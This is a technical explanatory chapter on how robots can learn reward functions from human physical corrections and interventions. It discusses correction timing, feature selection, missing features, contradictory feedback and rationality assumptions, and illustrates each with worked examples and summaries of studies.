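| For a separate reward per state and action, the robot has a second environment, a second discount factor, a suitable deadline or one known reward in each state | Potential shaping remains, which is harmless in the original room but may not be once the transition probabilities change |

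## What the timing of a correction, or its absence, reveals

Comparing C with R gives no information about what the robot did before the person intervened, because the shared steps cancel. Suppose the robot carries the cup over a rug cell in a corridor while the person does nothing, and the person intervenes only when the cup moves over the laptop. This suggests that a rug cell is less bad than a laptop cell.

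This adds the constraint b < a, where a and b are the earlier penalties for a laptop cell and a rug cell. The correction from R to C left 75% of the possible penalties, and the new constraint reduces that to 49% with no extra work from the person. But the inference needs four premises.

1. The person is watching. If they were looking at their phone in the corridor, their silence is no evidence about rugs.
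2. They have a limit on how much bad behaviour they will tolerate, and it doesn't change between the corridor and the laptop.
3. They foresee what the robot will do. Otherwise the cup may already have crossed the rug before they realised where it was going.
4. They act promptly. If they react late, the robot may blame whatever it was passing over at the time.

### Accepted and interrupted behaviour

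Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, turned premises like these into constraints, and gave a fuller account in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They assume that an expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The robot learns a score K(s, a), where a high score is bad, and always takes the action with the lowest score. Each episode gives three kinds of constraint:

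K(s, a) ≤ B for behaviour the expert accepted,
K(s, a) > B for the robot's behaviour just before the takeover,
K(s, a) < K(s, a′) for the expert's action a during the takeover and every alternative a′.

The threshold B can be any number, and Spencer and colleagues use 0. In their main experiments K is a weighted sum of features, so each constraint restricts K's weights to a half-space. These weights are different from the reward weights w. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action has to equal the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, but K doesn't have to satisfy any such equation. It only separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, which is enough for a robot whose aim is to avoid being interrupted.

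Spencer and colleagues make the problem easier to solve by replacing the constraints with penalties that grow with the size of each violation. As written, these penalties are all zero if K equals B everywhere, much as the all-zero reward satisfies every correction. A practical version needs to rule that solution out, for example with a margin around B.

The robot also has to decide how far back the bad behaviour began. Spencer and colleagues label the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. Their robot, a small car, plans 15 steps ahead, so it has usually been making bad plans for about that long when the expert takes over. They say 15 steps is usually much longer than the expert's reaction time.

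A robot that learns only from the takeovers may not learn to make them unnecessary. For example, a robot that always carries a cup over a laptop could learn to imitate perfectly how the person lifts the cup away, but the person would still have to intervene every time. The constraints from before the takeover teach the robot to avoid the laptop. Spencer and colleagues prove that these constraints can be enough by themselves, so in principle a robot could learn acceptable behaviour from emergency stops alone.

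They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that a human expert taught to turn right in a corridor. Learning from the expert's silence made the driving smoother but did not speed up learning. The method that ignored silence stopped colliding after 223 steps of expert control, compared with 311 for the method that used it. But it learned to weave from side to side because its data came mostly from abrupt recoveries. Its final jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the method that used silence and 0.0114 for the human.

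The expert had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible. In a simulated racing game with an inconsistent expert, the robot's performance plateaued at a lower level. In other simulations, a moderate threshold for intervening worked best, because intervening too early kept the robot from visiting situations it could have learned from, and intervening too late gave it too little feedback.

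### What the person expects the robot to do

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with a probability. It gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a counter. Whether you would stop the robot depends on what you expect it to do and on how bad the result would be, which differs between a glass jar and a plastic one.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s, where higher is now better. The person has an action a in mind and a mental model of the robot, which gives the probability of each action a′ it might take. They intervene with probability

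F(Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) under the mental model − c),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and c is the effort of intervening. The probability is one half when the expected benefit equals the effort. To get the overall chance of an intervention, the robot averages this over the actions the person might have in mind, using the noisy-choice formula with β = 1.

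Suppose breaking the glass jar loses 12 points, knocking over the plastic one loses 2, the person's own action loses none, and c is 3. If the person thinks the robot is 50% likely to hit the jar, the expected benefit of intervening is 6 points for glass and 1 for plastic, and they step in more than 99% of the time for glass and about 2% for plastic. But if they trust the robot and think it is only 10% likely to hit the glass jar, they step in about 4% of the time. From the lack of a correction alone, the robot can hardly tell whether the person trusts it and the jar is glass, or the person is wary of it and the jar is plastic.

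Korkmaz and Bıyık deal with this by training two neural networks together, one for the person's policy and one for their mental model. Under the noisy-choice formula, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities, so the policy network can supply every value the model needs. This leaves potential shaping undetermined, as with the noisy policies that Cao and colleagues studied. The method produces a policy that people should interrupt less often, but it does not produce a reward function.

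On a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three trajectories, while the rival methods improved little. In a study with 10 people, it predicted their interventions better than a plain neural network or a baseline that always predicted no intervention. The simulations are weaker evidence, because the simulated people followed the same intervention model that the robot assumed. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that the model considers only the current state and assumes people can accurately anticipate what the robot will do.

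### Whether people have a fixed limit

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of these premises. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole. The robot's plan was correct 25% of the time for half of them and 75% for the other half. Its motion was predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated to show early where it was going) or deliberately misleading. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning and that their pay depended on its success, but neither was true.

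| | Robot right 25% of the time | Robot right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before a correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People corrected the competent robot earlier, with both legible and predictable motion, and were more likely to correct it unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If so, the limit depends on the robot's record, and a robot that improves may get more corrections for the same behaviour. The timing result is less certain than its p-values imply, because the analysis treated each person's corrections as independent.

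Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary. This is surprising if limited foresight is what makes their judgments inaccurate, but each of the six conditions had only 10 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

Wang and colleagues recommend treating silence as a less reliable endorsement when the robot is highly competent, but the rates in the table support the opposite. People were about 32 times as likely to leave a success alone as a failure with the competent robot, compared with about 9 times with the poor one. Per person, that is less than one failure among 44 uncorrected attempts for the competent robot and about 5 among 21 for the poor one. The recommendation rests on separately reported failure shares of 7.1% and 4.1%, which don't fit these rates. It seems safer to conclude that silence was better evidence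 with the competent robot and corrections were better evidence with the poor one.

Another problem for the fixed limit is that people seem to react to a stretch of behaviour rather than a single action. In *RLIF* (2023), simulated experts usually intervene when the robot's current action is worse than their own by more than a set amount. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's current action was almost equally good whether or not people intervened, but its recent progress differed, and had usually stalled or reversed before they took over.

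Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model a person who is more likely to step in when the value of the robot's state has risen by less than a threshold over the last k steps. When they used this model to simulate people, it ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. The test covered only six algorithms, and the researchers had tuned the model on human data. They also measured progress with a value function from reinforcement learning, which may not match what the participants cared about.

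A robot can allow for both a changing limit and slow reactions. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, assume that a person intervenes when the total cost of the last few steps exceeds a limit. Take one stretch that led to an intervention and another of equal length that didn't. If the limit was at least as high during the first stretch as during the second, then

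cost of the interrupted stretch > its limit ≥ the other limit ≥ cost of the accepted stretch.

With a linear reward, this gives w·(Φ(accepted) − Φ(interrupted)) > 0, a half-space constraint on the reward weights alone. In the corridor example, this inference is valid only if the person was at least as tolerant when they stepped in at the laptop as when they let the rug pass.

To compare the limits, Zhu and colleagues ask the expert after each intervention how tolerant they had been. In their driving simulations, experts sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover, and these delayed interventions taught the car less than prompt ones. A driver who takes over just before the car hits a tree shows it how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues assume that people become more tolerant as a robot improves, the opposite of what Wang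 and colleagues found. A robot would do better to estimate whether tolerance rises or falls than to assume either.

### What the moment adds to the push

Timing may help the robot interpret the correction that follows, even if it is a poor guide to a fixed limit. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used data from 120 people on the same shape-sorting task. They trained a neural network to predict when a person would correct a given motion if the right hole were in a given place. All locations start out equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the most probable locations are those for which the network best predicts the actual moment of the correction.

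They combined this with the position where the person took hold of the arm and the direction in which the person first moved it. Timing and position together located the goal more accurately than either did alone, as long as the analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of the motion. With those included, adding the timing made the estimate worse. Timing also gave no improvement once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually let go very close to the right hole. So timing helped the robot guess early what the person was trying to do, but not learn the precise requirements of the task. A task with several competing requirements might give a different result.

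Late corrections are a serious limitation in practice. Of roughly 3,600 corrections in the data, only 876 appear to have come in the first 90% of the planned motion. Many people evidently waited until the robot had almost finished, when there was little left to foresee and little time in which the absence of a correction could count as approval of the outcome.

### Preferences from before and after the intervention

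Wang and Fitzgerald used those 876 corrections to learn a value function, which assigns a number to each moment of the robot's motion. Its inputs describe how the motion looks relative to a possible goal, such as whether the arm is moving straight towards it. The researchers used four methods to build pairs of moments or paths in which the first should have a higher value than the second.

- The corrected path has a higher average value than the rest of the robot's plan.
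- The corrected path has a higher value at each of 30 matched points along the two paths.
- Before the intervention, each moment has a higher value than the next, as if the person watched the motion get steadily worse.
- Before the intervention, the value rises to a peak and then falls. The algorithm has to estimate where the peak was.

The first two use how the person corrected the robot, and the last two use when the person did so. Wang and Fitzgerald then tested whether the learned values could be used to locate the goal and predict how many seconds remained before an intervention. They used KL divergence to measure errors in locating the goal. It is zero when the robot's probabilities match the target distribution around the true goal.

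| Preference pairs | Goal error, linear | Goal error, nonlinear | Forecasting error, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over plan, on average | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path over plan, at matched points | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Steady fall before the intervention | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Rise and fall before the intervention | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The matched points were best for locating the goal, and the steady fall was best for predicting interventions. But the steady fall also located the goal well, so the motion people watched before stepping in carried much of the same information as the correction itself. A model with a separate value function for each kind of pair performed about as well as the better of the two on each task. It significantly outperformed a version of Korkmaz and Bıyık's model that Wang and Fitzgerald adapted to learn values.

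Shuffling the order of the values before an intervention worsened forecasts for five of the six models, so those models were using how the values changed over time. This is more direct evidence that history matters than the earlier timing study provided, because that study didn't compare its network with one that had no memory. Performance also changed little on people whose corrections were not used in training, which suggests that people judged this task in similar ways.

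For the matched points, the linear model's goal error of 1.574 means that it typically gave places near the true goal about a fifth of the probability they should have had. The nonlinear model's error of 0.073 corresponds to about 93%. No single set of weights on these features could assign these probabilities accurately, perhaps because moving straight towards a hole matters differently at the start of the motion than at the end.

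This is a warning for methods that represent a reward as w·Φ, but it doesn't refute them, because the features can include products of simpler ones, as in Jain and colleagues' system. However, an engineer has to know which products to include, whereas a neural network can learn them from the data.

The learned values also differ from a reward as defined so far. Wang and Fitzgerald trained them to identify the known goals of the training tasks, so a low goal error on new corrections doesn't show that they match what people care about. Because the first kind of pair compares averages, it also ignores path length. In the cup example, D has an average reward of −1 per step and C about −1.17, so the comparison favors D even though its total reward is one point lower.

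Locating the goal and forecasting corrections are both indirect tests of how useful the learned values are to a robot. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't retrain a robot with those values, so we don't yet know whether people would have to correct it less often.

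## Unintended changes, missing features and imperfect people

The change from R to C satisfied w·ΔΦ ≥ 0 for the person's true weights, but the additive update still increased the learned reward for crossing rugs because the new path happened to cross one. The same problem arises when people correct a physical robot arm, since pushing a cup lower can easily tilt it too.

### One feature at a time

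Losey and colleagues assume that the person means to change only one feature with each push, although it may be a different feature each time. The robot has to guess which feature the person means. Ideally, it would work out how the feature sums of its best path would change if it adjusted each weight in turn, and pick the weight whose predicted change lines up best with ΔΦ. That takes too long while someone is pushing, so Losey and colleagues assume that adjusting a weight mostly changes its own feature. The robot then only has to find the feature that changed most, in either direction, and update its weight.

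Changing R to C gives ΔΦ = (2, −3, 1), and the largest change is in the laptop cells. With the same starting weights and step size as before,

new w = (−1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, −3, 0) = (−1, −1.5, 0).

Paths R, C, D and E now score −8.5, −6, −8 and −7, so the robot chooses C without being rewarded for crossing rugs. In the second room, it takes the direct path instead of the ten-step detour over six rug cells that it took after the additive update.

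The rule fails when a side effect is larger than the change the person wanted. Suppose the second person, whose weights are (−1, −5, −3), now changes C to D to keep the robot off the rug. Then ΔΦ = (2, 0, −1), so the largest change is in the number of steps. The robot raises the step weight to 0 and learns nothing about the rug. C and D then tie, so the robot may cross the rug again. The additive update would have given weights of (0, −1.5, −0.5), which at least make D the best path.

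The rule also depends on the units of each feature. If a step is 50 cm long and the robot measures its path in decimetres, C is 10 units longer than R, and the robot will infer that the first correction was about length. Units also affect the additive update, but they change only how much each weight moves, not which weights move.

Losey and colleagues normalise their features to have the same sensitivity, which helps but doesn't always single out one feature. Dividing each change by the range of that feature over the four paths turns (2, 0, −1) into (0.5, 0, −1), so the robot correctly picks the rug. But it turns (2, −3, 1) into (0.5, −1, 1), where the laptop and the rug tie.

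In the first simulation, a person wanted the robot to carry a cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the additive update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, both methods did equally well.

Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm that carried a cup too high. Only the height was wrong in one task, while in the other the robot also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the desired motion beforehand, and the researchers told them which method the robot was using and how it worked. The table compares the results of the one-feature rule with those of the additive update.

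| | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final error in height | Worse | Better |
| Final error in angle | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The worse result for height in the first task is surprising, because a task with one wrong weight fits the rule's assumption best. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. The robot would then have learned nothing about height from those pushes, whereas with the additive update it would have learned a little.

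Participants felt that the robot with the one-feature rule was better at updating what they meant to change and left them less to undo. But they did not spend significantly less time or force correcting it, and over the two tasks together the motion it carried out had about the same regret as without the rule. The rule therefore seems most useful when a robot has several things to learn and will repeat the task.

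According to Ngui and colleagues, StROL (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses stability analysis, the mathematics of whether a changing system settles down, to make online learning more robust to noisy and suboptimal feedback.

### When the robot lacks the feature

Picking one feature doesn't help if the robot lacks the right one. Suppose its only features are steps and rug cells. It then represents the change from R to C as two extra steps and one extra rug cell, or ΔΦ = (2, 1). Starting from (−1, 0), the additive update gives (0, 0.5), so the robot favors paths that cross rugs. The one-feature rule gives (0, 0), so every path gets the same reward. Neither result reflects that the person was thinking about a laptop.

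Tracking uncertainty isn't enough either, because the robot only compares the weights it can represent with one another. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot also check whether any of those weights explains the push. Wasted effort suggests that none does. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table will push it more or less straight down. If they push hard in another direction and the cup drops only slightly, they probably wanted something else.

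Let u be the push and u* the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature sums. They assume that the person first decides which feature sums they want and then chooses a push to obtain them. Under the noisy-choice model, only effort then distinguishes one suitable push from another. Using Laplace's method again, they find that the likelihood of β is proportional to

β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

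where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets the cost of effort. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

For example, suppose only downward force changes the height of the cup. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has ‖u‖² = 25 and ‖u*‖² = 9, a difference of 16. For a push of 3 down and 0.5 sideways, the difference is only 0.25, so the estimate of β is 64 times as high as for the first push. The absolute values mean little because they depend on λ.

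To learn what counts as a low β, they asked 12 people to correct one particular feature with a single push. They then calculated β as if the robot did or did not have that feature. It was significantly higher when the robot had it (p = 0.0017). With these data, the robot can estimate the probability p that a push was about something it can represent, and scale the update accordingly:

new w = old w + ηp ΔΦ.

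When p = 1, the update is the additive update, and when p = 0, the robot learns nothing. In the full method, p also depends on how well the new weights explain the push, so the robot must solve the equation numerically. Because people often change several features by accident, the robot estimates a separate β for each feature.

In another study, 12 people corrected the height or angle of a cup, and in half the tasks the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. The scaled update had significantly lower regret than the additive update in those tasks (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no sign of a difference in regret (p = 0.9991).

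Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not think the robot completed or understood the task better. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct a cup's angle makes nothing else worse but leaves the cup tilted.

The method can overlook a missing feature if a known one changes along with it. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot became confident from one of them that the person was avoiding the laptop. A robot with more features is more likely to make this mistake, because some combination of them will explain almost any single push. A low β may mean either that a feature is missing or that the noisy-choice model poorly describes how this person pushes.

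### Teaching the missing feature

A robot can ask for help when it detects that it may be missing a feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot stops when β falls below a threshold and asks the person for "feature traces". A feature trace is a movement of the robot's arm from a place where the new feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the arm above it and moves the arm away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

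A neural network learns to assign a feature value φ(s) to each state s. For two states on the same trace, it uses the noisy-choice formula with feature values instead of rewards:

P(s has the higher value) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training makes this probability high whenever s comes before s′. It also makes all the traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. This yields a lot of data from little work, since ten traces with 20 states each give a total of 1,900 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starts or ends that should have similar values.

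The method, called FERL, then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push that the robot couldn't explain. In the cup example, ΔΦ is (2, −3, 1) once the robot can count laptop cells, and the one-feature rule picks the laptop. The person has to know which feature is missing, but they presumably do, since it prompted their correction.

The researchers taught a real robot arm six features, including the distance to the table, whether a cup was upright, and how close the arm came to a person. They measured the error on 10,000 states, many of them far from any trace. The error fell as they added traces, and complex features needed more traces than simple ones.

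They also compared FERL with a deep network that learned the reward from demonstrations. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data and produced better trajectories between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. A demonstration shows the network only the overall result of several preferences, while a trace isolates one of them and includes bad states that a good demonstration would avoid.

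However, the researchers had worked out in advance which traces would be informative, and the pandemic kept them from testing the method with other people. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) reports a later study in which non-experts taught a simulated arm online. The participants found the method intuitive and taught useful features, but their traces were noisier than the researchers'. FERL's advantage over learning from demonstrations was less clear with the features they taught.

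### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

If another cup stands next to the laptop, a trace that leads away from the laptop may also lead away from that cup. Ngui and colleagues deal with this by replaying the same motion while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. Their method, FERRET, extends FERL to learn from these edits as well as from movements of the arm.

In the cup example, the person could leave R alone and slide the laptop out from under it. The feature sum of R would change from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 0, 0), so ΔΦ = (0, −3, 0). Only the laptop can explain this change. The change shows that crossing a laptop cell is not good, but it doesn't show how many extra steps the person would accept to avoid one.

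Changing R to C in the earlier example excluded a quarter of the possible penalties, but the edit excludes none because they all already had a laptop penalty of at least zero. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could reveal these trade-offs by moving an object just far enough to make the motion acceptable, but leave this to future work.

A network whose inputs mainly describe the arm's position will have trouble learning from edits when the arm repeats the same motion and only the laptop moves. FERRET's relational model therefore gives the network the arm's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and attributes such as whether it is open or fragile. Moving the laptop 10 cm to the left then changes the relative position in the same way as moving the arm 10 cm to the right.

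They tested this with a cup beside a laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models could learn this distinction from arm movements, and all gave a high penalty to the area around both objects. When the researchers moved only the laptop, the relational model learned something close to the true feature. Two graph-based models, which can also represent relations between objects, marked too large an area, and FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop.

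In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. FERL has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The graph-based models were best at ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed.

The researchers produced all the traces themselves and did not run a user study. Their results show that moving an object can resolve an ambiguity that moving the arm cannot, but they don't show that people would think to move the object. Someone who sees a cup heading over a laptop may well grab the arm first. Edits also can't teach preferences about the motion itself, such as its speed, so a robot would still need ordinary corrections.

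### Corrections that contradict each other

Even with the right features, people sometimes make a path worse or change their minds. Suppose the robot stores corrections as constraints, as in the work of Wilde and colleagues, and assumes that each correction gains at least 1 point. If someone changes R to C and later changes it back, no weights satisfy both constraints, so the feasible reward set is empty.

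One solution is to give each correction a slack variable ξ ≥ 0, as support vector machines do for examples they cannot classify correctly. The robot then requires only w·ΔΦ ≥ 1 − ξ and looks for weights that keep the total slack small, usually with a penalty on weights far from its initial guess. Another solution is the noisy-choice model with two options, where the robot minimises the sum of −ln P = ln(1 + exp(−β w·ΔΦ)) over all corrections. The table compares the two penalties for a single correction.

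| Gain in reward under the robot's weights, w·ΔΦ | Slack | −ln P with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| −12 | 13 | 12.00 |

In both cases, the penalty for violating a constraint grows roughly in proportion to the size of the violation, so a single large mistake can still strongly influence the result.

The two methods differ more when the same conflict recurs. Suppose the person changes R to C nine times and C to R once, and the robot has no other evidence. The total slack is smallest when C is 1 point better than R, and six changes against four would give the same result. In the noisy-choice model, the log-odds of choosing C are ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so C is 2.2 points better than R if β is 1 and 22 points better if β is 0.1.

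With slack variables, the majority determines which path is better, and the engineer's 1-point margin sets by how much. The noisy-choice model estimates that difference from the rate of disagreement, provided β is right. It can also show how certain the robot should be, while slack variables give only a single set of weights. Slack variables seem adequate for a robot that only needs a reasonable path, but the noisy-choice model is worth the extra computation if the robot will also ask questions or plan cautiously.

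Some corrections appear to contradict each other because the robot's model is missing a feature. If a person steers the robot around a rug only when the cup is full, and the model has no feature for how full the cup is, the corrections will look inconsistent. Both methods would treat this inconsistency as error, so an engineer should examine the corrections with the largest penalties before dismissing them as mistakes.

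### Assuming the wrong β

Researchers often use the same β for every kind of feedback, although steering a robot is usually harder than picking the better of two paths. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters, keeping the length of the weight vector fixed.

Their main finding is that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. In the cup example, when the second person picked C and the robot assumed that all four paths were available, it wrongly favoured the first person's weights by 2.7 to 1 with β = 1. With β = 5, the odds would be 148 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues prove that whenever a person picks something worse than the best option, the probability of that choice under the person's true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises.

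They also argue that if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes, but this is not always true. With β = 1, the first person's choice of C from the four paths has a probability of 0.73 under their true weights, (−1, −5, −1), but 0.95 under (−1, −5, 1), a vector of the same length that rewards rugs.

The simulations are better evidence that assuming a low β is safe. On 10 by 10 grids with tiles in four colours, robots that underestimated β had about the same regret as robots given the true β, although the weights they learned were further from the true weights.

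Estimating β also helped with some mistakes that did not follow the noisy-choice formula. The robot first estimated β from feedback about four reward functions that it already knew. One simulated demonstrator was short-sighted and also paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a path. The average regret, where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour, was 0.37 when the robot assumed β = 1 and 0.11 when it estimated β. A robot with an exact model of both biases had a regret of 0.05. But estimating β made no difference when the demonstrator was too optimistic about what would happen.

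Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The grid advanced one step six times a second, and the agent kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

Estimating β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The improvement was clearest when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because β then affected both what the robot requested and how it interpreted the answer.

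The best kind of feedback to request also depends on β. In simulations that used the same β for demonstrations and comparisons, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high but less informative when it was low. Starting with demonstrations is therefore a poor choice when the person finds them hard to give.

Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but not corrections. How much a wrong β matters for corrections probably depends on the choice set, since a robot that compares C only with R can hardly tell the two people apart even with β = 5.

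β probably also varies from one kind of correction to another, since shoving a moving arm is less precise than dragging a waypoint on a screen. Researchers could measure it by asking people to correct a robot towards a known goal, as many studies of physical corrections already do. This would help with missing features too, because a robot can't tell whether a push is unusually inefficient until it knows how much effort that person normally wastes.
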